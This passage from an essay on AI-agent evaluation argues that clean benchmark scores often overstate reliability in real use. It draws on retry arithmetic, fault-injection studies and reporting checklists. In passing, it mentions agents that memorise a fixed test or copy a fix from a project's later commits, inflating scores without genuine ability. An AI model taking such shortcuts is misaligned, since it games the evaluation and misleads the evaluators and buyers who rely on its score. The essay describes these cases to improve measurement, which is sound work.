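3. In the richer version, the ideal agent can choose this policy or any policy that uses y. Its best success rate therefore cannot be lower.

Feedback needs no separate proof, because a single-shot plan is a policy that ignores everything after the first observation. An ideal agent that receives feedback can do at least as well as one that doesn't, since it could still carry out the best single-shot plan. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes this result as well known in control theory and gives the same reason, that a decision maker can always ignore the information.

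*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) derives it from the fact that choosing the best action after each possible message is worth at least as much, on average, as choosing one action before the message arrives. In the fare example, following the tool's answer succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the best guess without it.

The richer version often makes an existing message less noisy rather than adding a separate one. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who had only the better signal could produce the worse one by adding random noise. The 60% fare tool is a garbling of the 90% tool, because an agent could imitate it by flipping the better tool's answer 37.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6). A theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953 implies that an ideal agent with the better tool does at least as well in every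 decision, whatever the stakes.

Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is not a garbling of another, it is the more useful of the two for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, calls his ranking a partial order because many pairs of signals have no rank. A screenshot of the airline's website and the page's underlying structure are probably such a pair. Each leaves out something the other shows, so neither can be a noisy copy of the other, and the theorem does not make either format the harder condition.

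The proof assumes that getting the extra information takes no actions or time. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that the expected value of an observation in a POMDP is never negative, but an agent may have to use an action to get it, which is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than what the agent gives up. An optional query cannot hurt an ideal agent, which would skip it if it weren't worthwhile, but a harness that forces the agent to read a long status report before every call can hurt if the task is timed.

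The theorem also does not cover agents that fall short of ideal. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019), a study of when to inspect and repair structures, proves that information never has negative value under the optimal maintenance policy, but shows that it can under other policies. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) examines decision makers who do not revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. For some of their updating rules, no ranking of decisions by value agrees with the ranking of signals by how informative they are.

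Language-model agents are in this position because each has only the policy that its training and harness gave it. Experiments are needed to find out whether extra information helps such an agent.

The result can also fail when other parties are involved, even if everyone is perfectly rational. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example in which two players take turns guessing the colour of a card, and the second hears the first's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player names the opposite of the first's guess, and each can expect $3. When both know it, both name the true colour and get only $2. The proof for the ideal agent holds the rest of the environment fixed, but here one player's information changes what the other does. An agent that negotiates with another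 company's agent could face the same problem.

Some measurements assume that harder conditions never help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness to faults as the success rate with injected faults divided by the normal success rate, and caps the result at 1. An agent that rose from 60% to 66% under faults would get the same perfect score as one that stayed at 60%. The cap also makes an agent that is unaffected by faults look slightly fragile on average, because random dips lower its score but random gains can't raise it above 1.

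### Why chance is different

The proof compares policies in one environment, so it does not apply when the environment's dynamics change. Moving from the frozen database to the live system changes the transition function. The same policy then leads to different states, and the second step of the proof fails.

Moving from the frozen copy to the live system can raise or lower the success rate. If the later flight is full in the frozen copy, no sequence of calls can put the passenger on it, so even an ideal agent fails every time. On the live system, another customer might cancel, and an agent that kept checking could take the seat. Chance lowers the success rate if it only adds ways to fail, such as timeouts, but the definition of a stochastic environment doesn't require that.

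Only one comparison of this kind gives a bound like the one for information. Imagine that all the chance events of a live run were settled before it began, and call the complete list ω. It would include which calls time out and when each seat sells. An agent that knew ω would face a deterministic environment, and it could always ignore ω and act like an agent that did not know it. Therefore

average over ω of (best success rate knowing ω) ≥ best success rate not knowing ω

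This is the same result as the information theorem, if the theorem's unknown state includes all future chance events. For example, suppose two later flights have one seat each. Another customer is about to buy one of the two seats, with equal probability, and the agent has time for only one purchase. An agent that knows which seat will go succeeds every time, while an agent that doesn't know succeeds at most 50% of the time.

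A frozen benchmark contains one particular ω, so it does not measure the left-hand side of the inequality. That ω may be unusually easy or hard, and the agent normally doesn't know it in advance. If the evaluator happens to fix the version in which the 3 p.m. seat sells, an agent that always tries for 3 p.m. scores 0% and one that always tries for 5 p.m. scores 100%, although both would succeed half the time on the live system. An agent that has memorised the solution to a fixed test in effect knows ω, so its score can be far above anything it could achieve in use.

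### Ten steps at 95% each

A constructed example is the easiest way to see how much the conditions can matter. Its figures are assumptions, and the 95% in particular is not an estimate for any real agent. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of the records that agents leave for auditors, likewise does not treat any of the popular per-step reliability figures as empirical, because such claims often spread through secondary summaries whose denominators don't match.

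Suppose a rebooking has ten steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The run succeeds only if every step does. In some versions of this example, the agent may retry a failed step once, but only if it detects the failure. Irreversible steps can't be retried, because the effects of a failed attempt can't be undone.

| Conditions | Calculation | Success over ten steps |
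|---|---|---|
| No retries | 0.95^10 | 59.9% |
| One retry per step, every failure detected | (1 − 0.05²)^10 = 0.9975^10 | 97.5% |
| One retry per step, 60% of failures detected | (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.95)^10 = 0.9785^10 | 80.5% |
| One retry per step, every failure detected, one step irreversible | 0.9975^9 × 0.95 | 92.9% |
| One retry per step, 60% of failures detected, one step irreversible | 0.9785^9 × 0.95 | 78.1% |

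The agent is equally good at each attempt in all five rows of the table. A reader who sees "97.5%" without the test conditions cannot tell whether to expect 97.5%, 80.5% or 59.9% from a system where errors are harder to notice or retries are impossible. The test may also have been harder than actual use. If the evaluator allowed no retries but the finished product does, the published 59.9% is far below what customers will get.

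Imperfect detection has the largest effect among the versions with retries, and agents do miss failures. *DeployBench* (2026) asked agents built on five leading models to get the software from published research papers running on a bare machine. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own, which *DeployBench* describes as a problem of judging whether the task is complete. This is evidence against assuming that an agent notices everything that goes wrong, though it doesn't support the 60% in the table, which is a rate per step.

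The results also assume that attempts fail independently. Suppose the airline's system has good days, when every step succeeds, and equally many bad days, when each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90. The average is still 95%. Without retries, success over ten steps is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9^10 = 67.4%, higher than 59.9% because more of the failures occur in runs that would have failed anyway. With one retry per step and full detection, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99^10 = 95.2%, lower than 97.5% because a retry on a bad day is more likely to fail too. If a fault lasts for the whole run, the same call fails every time, so retrying doesn't help and the rate falls back to 59.9%.

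### Ding and Wang's bound

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to environments in general. It claims that an agent's probability of completing k steps is at most δ^k, where δ is the environment's "determinism quality". For a purchasing task with six steps, from finding suppliers to checking delivery, this upper bound is 53% at δ = 0.9 and 26% at δ = 0.8. Ding and Wang, who both work at the e-commerce company Alibaba Group, argue that developers should redesign online services for agents instead of relying on agents to cope with services built for people.

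They state four assumptions:

- δ is the probability that the environment's response to a well-formed request is correct, as judged by an independent check against the facts.
- Each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.
- The agent does not retry.
- Recovering from a failed step takes time, and the agent does not ignore a failed check.

Despite its name, determinism quality (δ) measures correctness. Ding and Wang acknowledge this, noting that an environment that always returns the same wrong answer has δ = 0, while one whose answers vary may have a high δ. The result is therefore a reason to make environments correct, but not a reason to make them deterministic.

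Under the stated assumptions, δ^k is the exact probability rather than a bound, as the proof notes. Ding and Wang write "at most" to allow for steps that are not independent. But they also show that success can exceed the product when failures cluster by session, as with the good and bad days above (67.4% success against a product of 59.9%). A better reason for "at most" would be that δ leaves out the agent's own mistakes, such as booking the wrong passenger, which can make it fail even in a perfect environment.

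Ding and Wang respond that correlation changes the numbers but not the exponential decline, unless some sessions are perfect. This is too strong. Suppose the per-step success rate differs between sessions and is spread evenly from 90% to 100%, so that practically no session is perfect. The success rate over k steps is then 10 × (1 − 0.9^(k+1)) / (k + 1). Over 100 steps that is 9.9%, compared with 0.6% for a constant 95%. For long chains, doubling the number of steps only halves the success rate, a much slower decline than an exponential one.

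For agents that retry, they replace δ with 1 − (1 − δ)^r, which gives [1 − (1 − δ)^r]^k. They call r the number of retries, but it must count all attempts, including the first, because r = 1 gives δ^k. With δ = 0.95, k = 10 and r = 2, the formula gives the 97.5% in the table. It likewise assumes that the agent detects every failure and can undo it.

They reasonably point out that time, cost and rate limits keep r small, and add that if a run has a fixed total of retries, each step's share shrinks as the chain grows. But dividing the retries equally overstates the problem, because only failed steps need one. In the ten-step example, an average of 0.5 steps per run fail on the first attempt. If the agent has just two retries but can use them at any step, it succeeds with probability 0.95^10 × (1 + 10 × 0.05 + 55 × 0.05²) = 98.0%. This success rate is slightly higher than with one retry reserved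 for each of the ten steps.

The table contradicts the claim on which Ding and Wang base their case for redesigning environments, that a more deterministic environment brings exponential returns and a more robust model brings linear ones at best. If an agent detects all failures instead of 60%, its success rate per step rises from 97.85% to 99.75%, and that gain compounds over the ten steps just as an improvement in the environment would.

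Their practical proposal does not depend on the bound. They concede that the arithmetic is standard and say that their contribution is a measurement programme, in which services would publish δ much as they now publish uptime. A reader could learn something about the conditions from that figure if it came with the number of steps, the retry rules and some indication of whether failures cluster.

### Confidence limits and pass@k

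An upper bound that comes from the conditions differs from the upper end of a confidence interval, which allows for luck in the runs and tasks sampled. HAL's score of 54.0% for Claude Opus 4.1 corresponds to 27 of 50 airline tasks, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 67%. According to Milletarì and Kundu, enough repeated attempts can make the uncertainty about a benchmark's own average arbitrarily small, but performance on a wider population of tasks is a separate question. Performance under other conditions is also a separate question.

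The upper bound must allow for sampling error, because a published score is only an estimate. If the agent's true rate in the test is 60% and it scored 54% through bad luck, it could achieve 57% in use even if all four premises hold. A careful reader would therefore take the upper confidence limit as the bound. For this test, which has only 50 tasks, that limit is 67%, 13 points above the published score.

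Pass@k is also at least as high as pass@1, but that is because it counts the same runs more generously under the same conditions. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer infrastructure, gave each agent three attempts at each of 12 tasks. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code averaged 89.2% with partial credit. It achieved a perfect result in 28 of 36 attempts (77.8%), and at least once on 10 of the 12 tasks (83.3%). These figures differ because they score the same runs by different rules, and none of them measures how the agent would perform if the infrastructure behaved differently.

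### Lower bounds on capability, upper bounds on reliability

Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities usually describe scores as lower bounds, which seems to contradict the argument. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that an evaluation can establish a minimum level of capability but cannot rule out a higher one. Testers may not have found the best way to use the model. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. With a new harness, it exploited 71% when given one attempt at each flaw, and all of them when given several.

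The amount of computation allowed has a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats capability as a curve that rises with the computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound. The Decoder reports that in the institute's study, success on software tasks rose by about 25 percent when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results as a conservative lower bound even with larger budgets, because the study used only one fairly simple harness.

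There is no contradiction, because capability and reliability in use are different quantities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". For a success rate, this amounts to the best rate that anyone could get from the model with a good harness, a generous budget and favourable conditions. Reliability in use is the rate that one particular agent achieves where someone relies on it. A published score can lie between them:

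reliability in use ≤ published score ≤ capability

In the ten-step example, suppose the evaluator tests an agent that detects 60% of its failures and may retry each step once. The published score is 80.5%. With a better checker, the same model would reach 97.5%, so 80.5% is a lower bound on its capability. If the airline uses the original agent on a system where one step is irreversible, the agent's success rate is 78.1%, so 80.5% is also an upper bound on its reliability in use.

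Each inequality depends on its own assumptions. The left one fails if the customer's agent is better than the one in the test. On SWE-bench Pro, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in a standardised harness, so the lower score was not an upper bound for Claude Code users.

The right-hand inequality fails if the agent's successes were not genuine. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts threats to a score into those that inflate it relative to the agent's true capability and those that deflate it. An agent that copies a fix from a project's later commits has not shown that it can write the fix, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new bugs. A score can safely be called a lower bound on capability only after someone has checked for such shortcuts.

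A single success can be strong evidence that an agent can do a task, but almost no evidence that it can do so reliably. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involved live forms and a real review. The agent succeeded, although a person had to step in once when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. For such tests, they recommend also reporting, where possible, the success rate for a given budget or pass@k for a large k.

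Which way to err depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with an attack should worry about a score that is too low. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives the results of one biology test both as measured and with every refusal counted as a success. The difference can be large. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the same test as measured and 83.8% with refusals counted as successes. The adjusted figure allows for refusals but not for a weak harness, so it is still not guaranteed to be an upper bound on capability.

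An airline choosing an agent has the opposite worry, because it counts a refused request as a failed run. Even a test with no failures would not prove the agent reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within its instructions, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

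## Whether harder conditions lower scores in practice

Experiments can check two claims in the upper-bound argument: that benchmark conditions are usually easier than the conditions of use, and that harder conditions do not raise the success rate. To check the second, an evaluator changes one condition and keeps the agent, tasks and grader the same. If the score falls, the result fits the bound. A large fall means that the bound is loose, with the published figure far above what users will get. If the score clearly rises, the bound fails for that agent and condition. Few published experiments are this well controlled, and several lack a proper baseline.

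### Visible and silent tool faults

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares tool faults that an agent can see with faults that it has to notice for itself. Its 382 tasks cover 100 kinds of professional work, such as triaging emergency patients and processing customs declarations. A language model simulates the environment, generating each tool's response from a description of the starting state and the rules. A task takes about 16 tool calls on average. In the versions with faults, each run contains two faults by default. Each fault affects two calls in a row, so together they affect about a quarter of the calls. The faults are temporary, so an agent that calls again later gets the correct response.

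Visible faults, such as timeouts and server errors, lowered the average success rate from 67.5% to 62.6%. Silent faults, such as an out-of-date value or a list cut off after one or two items, lowered it to 53.4%. Both kinds of fault had the same remedy, so most of the extra loss probably came from agents not detecting the silent faults. The success rate in the ten-step example also fell sharply when the agent missed some of its failures.

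The evaluator creates the faults by adding instructions to the simulating model, which may not follow them exactly, so the faults are less controlled than they sound. The three averages also seem to leave out some of the 15 models, because the reported average without faults is 67.5%, while the average for all 15 is 64.9%. The comparison still holds if all three averages cover the same models.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, report larger falls. They added noise to customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, to tasks from a similar benchmark called VitaBench, and to research questions. Their tool noise includes failed calls, missing data, wrong facts and irrelevant text. Their user noise includes vague or contradictory requests and changes of subject. On τ²-Bench, some of the models with reasoning switched on scored as follows:

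| Model | No added noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% |
| GLM-4.6 | 75% | 56% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 57% | 65% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 68% |
| Average of all 25 configurations | 64% | 42% | 56% |

Across all the tasks, 125 scores with noise can be compared with the same configuration's score without it. The score was lower with noise in 123 of these comparisons, unchanged in one, and one point higher in the other, which is less than the variation between runs. The noise also changed the ranking. Qwen3-Max had the highest score without noise but tied for fourth with tool noise.

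This is strong evidence that noise lowers scores, but we can learn little from it about how far they would fall in ordinary use, where tool failures aren't timed to do the most damage. Wang and colleagues took the kinds of noise from logs of real interactions, but tuned the noise generator to hurt a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

*ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with over 300 tools in seven simulated software systems, finds that agents tend to skip essential checks of the environment and to explain away failures they could still recover from. Either habit can turn a recoverable fault into a failed run. The benchmark's simulated API failures depend on a seed, so an evaluator can reproduce them for another agent.

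### Experiments in which faults made little difference

Rabanser and colleagues found much smaller effects. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. They then repeated the tests with three kinds of change:

- **Faults.** Each tool call had a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault.
- **Formats.** Field names, dates and the layout of tool responses changed, but their meaning stayed the same.
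- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

The faults and the new formats lowered most models' scores only slightly. Rewording produced much larger differences between models, especially on GAIA, where several did markedly worse. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with genuine technical failures but have trouble with a change of phrasing.

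The fault injection method may explain part of the surprise. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software that triggers a fault also retries the call up to three times before the fault reaches the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. Since 20% of calls trigger a fault, the agent sees one in about 2.1% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105). In a task with ten calls, the agent would see a fault in about 19% of runs, compared with 89% if every fault had reached it.

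About 90% of these faults are also visible, such as timeouts and rate limits. The rest, about one call in 500, are truncated, empty or malformed responses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents cope with occasional visible faults when the system retries failed calls automatically. It barely tests silent faults, which caused most of the drop in scores in *OccuBench*.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording did less harm on the airline tasks because only a few sequences of tool calls are valid there, whereas a slight misreading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search. But rewording doesn't always make a task harder. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, which gives away two steps of the answer. If such versions raised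 a model's overall score above its baseline, the robustness measure, which is capped at 1, would not show the increase.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined faults with reworded instructions on a much smaller set of tasks. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in 1,280 runs. Faults affected up to a fifth of calls and went straight to the agent, with no automatic retries in between. Each type of fault had 80 runs:

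| Faults injected | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 of 80 | 98.75% |
| Truncated responses only | 78 of 80 | 97.50% |
| A mixture | 77 of 80 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and suggests that a mixture of faults may help agents adapt. The data are too limited to support either conclusion. The gap between timeouts and rate limits is four runs, which chance alone would produce about one time in five. The mixture beat rate limits by only two runs.

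The baseline is also doubtful. Gupta gives Gemini's success rate without faults or rewording as 96.88%, which corresponds to 155 of 160 runs. But only 80 of its runs had neither, so the figure must include runs with faults. Gupta concludes that faults do more harm than rewording, reporting that they lowered one harness's score by 7.5 points and the other's by 10. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the table, unless faults did most of their harm when the instructions were also reworded. Rewording lowered Gemini's successes from 155 to 141 of 160 runs, about 9 points, so the figures don't show that either did more harm than the other. They also come from the same 20 tasks repeated many times, and may not hold for other tasks.

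### The grid game of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines chance, partial observation and changing rules in one game. The player must collect three keys on a square grid and leave through a door, usually within about 200 steps. It sees only a 5×5 window centred on itself, and up to a fifth of the cells in view may be shown incorrectly. Up to a tenth of its moves fail. The rules change every 25 steps, the player may be moved elsewhere every 50, and its abilities change every 100.

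Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes, with all of these disturbances switched on:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The best success rate was 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. Each rate comes from 50 games, so the 95% Wilson intervals are 37% to 63% and 26% to 52%, and even that difference could be due to chance. The player also sees a smaller share of a larger grid. The outer cells are walls, so a player near the middle of the smallest grid sees the whole interior. On the largest grid, the window covers at most 25 of the 64 interior cells.

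Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe these results as a gap between solving a task under ideal conditions and coping with realistic ones, but they give no comparable result with the disturbances switched off. The only games without disturbances are at the zero ends of the charts for their single-factor tests, where each point is an average of five games. The main table therefore shows that the models did badly in a hard game, but not how much of that was due to the disturbances.

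100% may not be the right standard of comparison either, because a player needs three keys and the default map starts with two. The third has to come from a hidden cell or from a "rule tile", which turns into a key half the time if the player has enough energy. On a map with only two rule tiles and no hidden key, both tiles would fail a quarter of the time, and even a perfect player would lose those games.

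The single-factor tests switched everything off and then varied one disturbance at a time, with Qwen3 left out. More hazards generally lowered the success rate. Other results went the opposite way:

- GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with moderate errors in what they saw than with none.
- GPT-5 mini did best when the most cells were hidden. It also used the action that reveals hidden cells more often, an average of 2.6 times per game compared with none when nothing was hidden.
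- GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it to another part of the grid every ten steps, although less frequent moves could hurt it.

These results are the most direct challenge to the claim that harder conditions never raise the score, but five games per point are too few to refute it. A model that wins 60% of its games at every setting has a 0.6^5, or about 8%, chance of winning all five at a given setting. Among 20 such points, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 80%, and the charts contain more than 20 points.

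An analysis in the same paper that pools all the games also conflicts with the last result. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka read it as showing that sudden moves and rule changes make GPT-5.2 more likely to lose. This evidence is weak too, because the analysis's models predicted wins and losses correctly only about 60% of the time. Repeating the single-factor tests with a few hundred games per setting would probably settle the question.

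### METR's messy tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, compared different tasks instead of changing the conditions of the same ones. It rated tasks on 16 features that make them "messy". According to a review of the paper, these include irreversible mistakes, limited resources that every attempt uses up, events that the agent may or may not have caused, and success that is hard to measure. Several overlap with chance, weak feedback and partial observation.

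The essay *The length of horizons* quotes METR's figures on task messiness. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. By METR's estimate, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On one of METR's task sets, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation METR was trying to explain.

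The low messiness scores support the claim that benchmarks are easier than real use, at least for this benchmark. The link between messiness and failure is weaker evidence that harder conditions lower scores, because messy tasks may be difficult for other reasons. Extending the trend to real projects in a straight line would be a mistake. A task with a messiness score of 12 is almost 9 points above METR's average, so its predicted success rate would be about 70 percentage points lower, which is impossible if the rate starts below 70%.

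The agents in that analysis date from early 2025 or before, so their success rates are out of date. METR found that agents had been improving at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, so a gap between the two can persist even as scores on both rise.

METR (2026) still lists the difference between messy and clean tasks among the limitations of its measurements, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. It is still unclear which features matter. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an outside analysis, tested several simple explanations of where agents do well and found little or no support for any of them, though its author attributes this mostly to the method and the data. It also quotes METR's suggestion that agents do better on a newer set of tasks, MirrorCode,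 because the tasks have precise, checkable specifications or because AI companies already train on similar ones. Only the first explanation would be evidence about the effect of conditions.

### Random slips that free an agent from a loop

An agent may repeat a failing action for as long as it gets the same response. A random slip or an unexpected observation can break this cycle, but in a deterministic environment nothing outside the agent will break it.

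Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment succeeds in 70% of its runs and gets stuck in a loop in the other 30%. Now add random disturbances that break the loop with probability 0.1 each time round but also ruin 5% of all runs. If the agent can go round the loop 20 times before it reaches the step limit, it escapes with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If it always finishes the task after escaping, its success rate rises to 0.95 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.88), or about 92%.

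An ideal agent would not need the help of a slip that replaces its action with another available one, because it could have chosen that action at random itself. But being moved across the grid could help even an ideal agent, because no action in the game does that.

This possibility means that harder conditions can sometimes raise a score, but there is little evidence so far that this happens often enough to matter. The evidence consists of a few data points from the grid game, each based on five games, and one algorithm in the Atari experiments that seemed to do better on *Space Invaders* with sticky actions. For most agents, it is still reasonable to expect harder conditions to lower the score, though not in every case. The exception matters most for an agent whose logs show that it often gets stuck.

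### Extra information that distracts

The theorem about information assumes that an agent can ignore whatever it doesn't need. *DuMateBench* shows that real agents can be bad at this. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 in five harnesses and added misleading files to the workspace, such as old backups, duplicates and versions with conflicting figures. The highest noise level altered or duplicated up to ten files per task, and scores fell by 20.1 points in Hermes, 18.5 in Claude Code, 10.5 in OpenCode and 9.5 in OpenClaw.

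In the fifth harness, DuMate, the score fell by only 1.7 points. The tasks came from sessions on DuMate's own platform, and several of the researchers work at Baidu, which may have given it an advantage. Still, the other four results also differ widely although the model was the same, so how much clutter hurts depends heavily on the harness. (The score here combines checks of explicit requirements with a language model's rating of quality, so these are not falls in a success rate.)

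The misleading files were not labelled, and an agent with the clean workspace could produce the cluttered one by adding random files. The cluttered workspace is therefore a garbling of the clean one in Blackwell's sense, so it provides no additional information despite containing more files. This makes it the harder condition, and scores fell, as the upper-bound argument predicts.

To refute the claim that agents do better in practice when they see more of what matters, a test would have to add information that is true, relevant and clearly marked, and still produce a lower score. The robot tests by Tao and colleagues come closest, but the agents with more information also had a different type of network. Distraction shows that the theorem for ideal agents cannot simply be applied to real ones, but it doesn't yet refute the claim.

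### Tests that are harsher than use

Some tests are deliberately harder than anything a user is likely to encounter. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends such tests because random testing may rarely produce the riskiest conditions. Engineers call this accelerated testing. The evaluator might run many more task cycles than normal, feed the system corrupted data or inject tool faults. The purpose is to find out how the system fails and whether it detects the failure and recovers.

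A test that puts a serious fault in every run usually gives a score far below the success rate in use. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of normal runs and 50% of runs with the fault. It will score 50% on the test. If the fault occurs in only 5% of runs in use, the agent will succeed 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 88% of the time. A buyer who read the 50% as an upper bound on success in use would reject an agent that works well.

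The argument fails for this stress test because the test conditions are not easier than the conditions of use. Harder conditions still lower scores, which is why the stress test gave only 50%. *AgentNoiseBench*, with noise tuned to do as much damage as possible, is probably a test of this kind. So is a benchmark with tight memory or time limits that users don't have. To estimate reliability in use from a stress test, a reader needs the results with and without the fault, and an estimate of how often the fault occurs in use. Pan and colleagues hold more generally that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

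### Where the bound holds

The evidence that a clean test score is an upper bound on performance in use is strongest when the only difference in use is added silent faults or misleading data. Scores fell in nearly every comparison in *AgentNoiseBench*, and by 14 points on average in *OccuBench*. In these conditions, the clean score is an upper bound, but it is probably well above what a buyer will get.

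The loss in score can be bounded much more tightly when faults are visible and temporary, especially if the surrounding software retries failed calls. The average loss ranged from very little to about five points, depending on how many faults reached the agent. Under these conditions, the published score is also a reasonable estimate of reliability in use, provided that users phrase their requests about as clearly as those in the test.

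The bound is wrong for stress tests and for agents that do better in use because they have a better harness or tools than in the test. It may also be wrong for agents that get stuck in loops until a random disturbance frees them, but this still has to be tested in an experiment with enough runs.

The airline's live system does not exactly match any of these cases. Its timeouts are visible, but after one, the agent may have to decide whether to repeat a payment without knowing if the first went through. None of these experiments measured how often agents make that decision correctly.

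## What to state in an evaluation report, with a worked example

The airline cannot tell which of those experiments its own case resembles until it knows the conditions behind its agent's score. The conditions statement in an evaluation report gives those conditions. The usual engineering definition of reliability already requires such a statement. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions".

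### The fields of a conditions statement

The table lists nine fields. Those marked with an asterisk must appear even in a short report, such as a product page or a leaderboard entry.

| Field | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent* | Model version, harness version, reasoning effort, and how much of the history the harness keeps | The same model can score very differently in another harness |
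| Randomness* | Whether the same action can have different effects, and whether seeds and starting states change between runs | A high pass^k shows that the agent copes with chance only if the test contained some |
| Feedback* | Whether the agent sees outputs, error messages or the grader's verdict, and whether it may change its plan | An agent can repair only the mistakes it notices |
| Attempts and resets* | How often the agent may repeat a step or restart the task | Some users cannot offer a second attempt |
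| Observation* | What the agent sees without asking, what it must look up, and what stays hidden | Looking things up is a task in itself, and hidden facts force the agent to guess |
| Reversibility | Which mistakes the agent cannot undo | Feedback after an irreversible mistake comes too late |
| Limits | Time, steps, tokens and memory, and how many runs reached a limit | A slow success counts as a failure under a strict limit |
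| Tasks and runs* | Task set and version, number of tasks, runs per task, counting rule, and any runs left out | These determine how precise the figure is and what it describes |
| Known differences from use* | Anything users will meet that the test did not contain, or the reverse | The reader needs to know which way the score is likely to move |

A short report can leave out reversibility and limits if they made no difference to the result, for example because every run finished well within its time limit.

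An evaluator who has not checked a condition should write "not checked". This applies especially to determinism, which people tend to assume when the environment is ordinary software. Evaluators should call an environment "deterministic" only if a replay test supports it. If the seed changed between runs, the report should give the number of different seeds, but their values can stay private.

The observation field should also include things that nobody meant the agent to see. Microsoft ran an evaluation to find out which cloud provider coding agents would choose if the instructions didn't name one. The workspace belonged to a user called "azureuser", so every file path contained the name of Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure. The agent picked Azure, and the evaluators could not tell whether it would have done so anyway. In another Microsoft test, several models given the same instructions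 chose Microsoft's .NET platform on a Windows machine and Python or Node.js on a Linux one.

When a test container crashes, excluding the run is fair if the aim is to compare models. But a crash during rebooking would still leave a passenger without a new flight, so the report should state how many runs the evaluator excluded for this reason.

### What existing guidance covers

Several organisations and research groups have published advice on reporting evaluations, but most of it covers only part of the table. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list for agents, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applies it to ten well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench, τ-bench and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in their tasks, such as shortcuts that let an agent pass without the ability under test. Seven had graders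 that could misjudge the outcome. All ten had limitations in their reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

The checklist has 13 items on reporting. They call on developers to:

- publish the data and the evaluation software, and guard against contamination (test material ending up in a model's training data);
- say which ability the benchmark measures and why its tasks measure it;
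- describe any flaws they could not remove, what they did about them, and how much the flaws affect scores;
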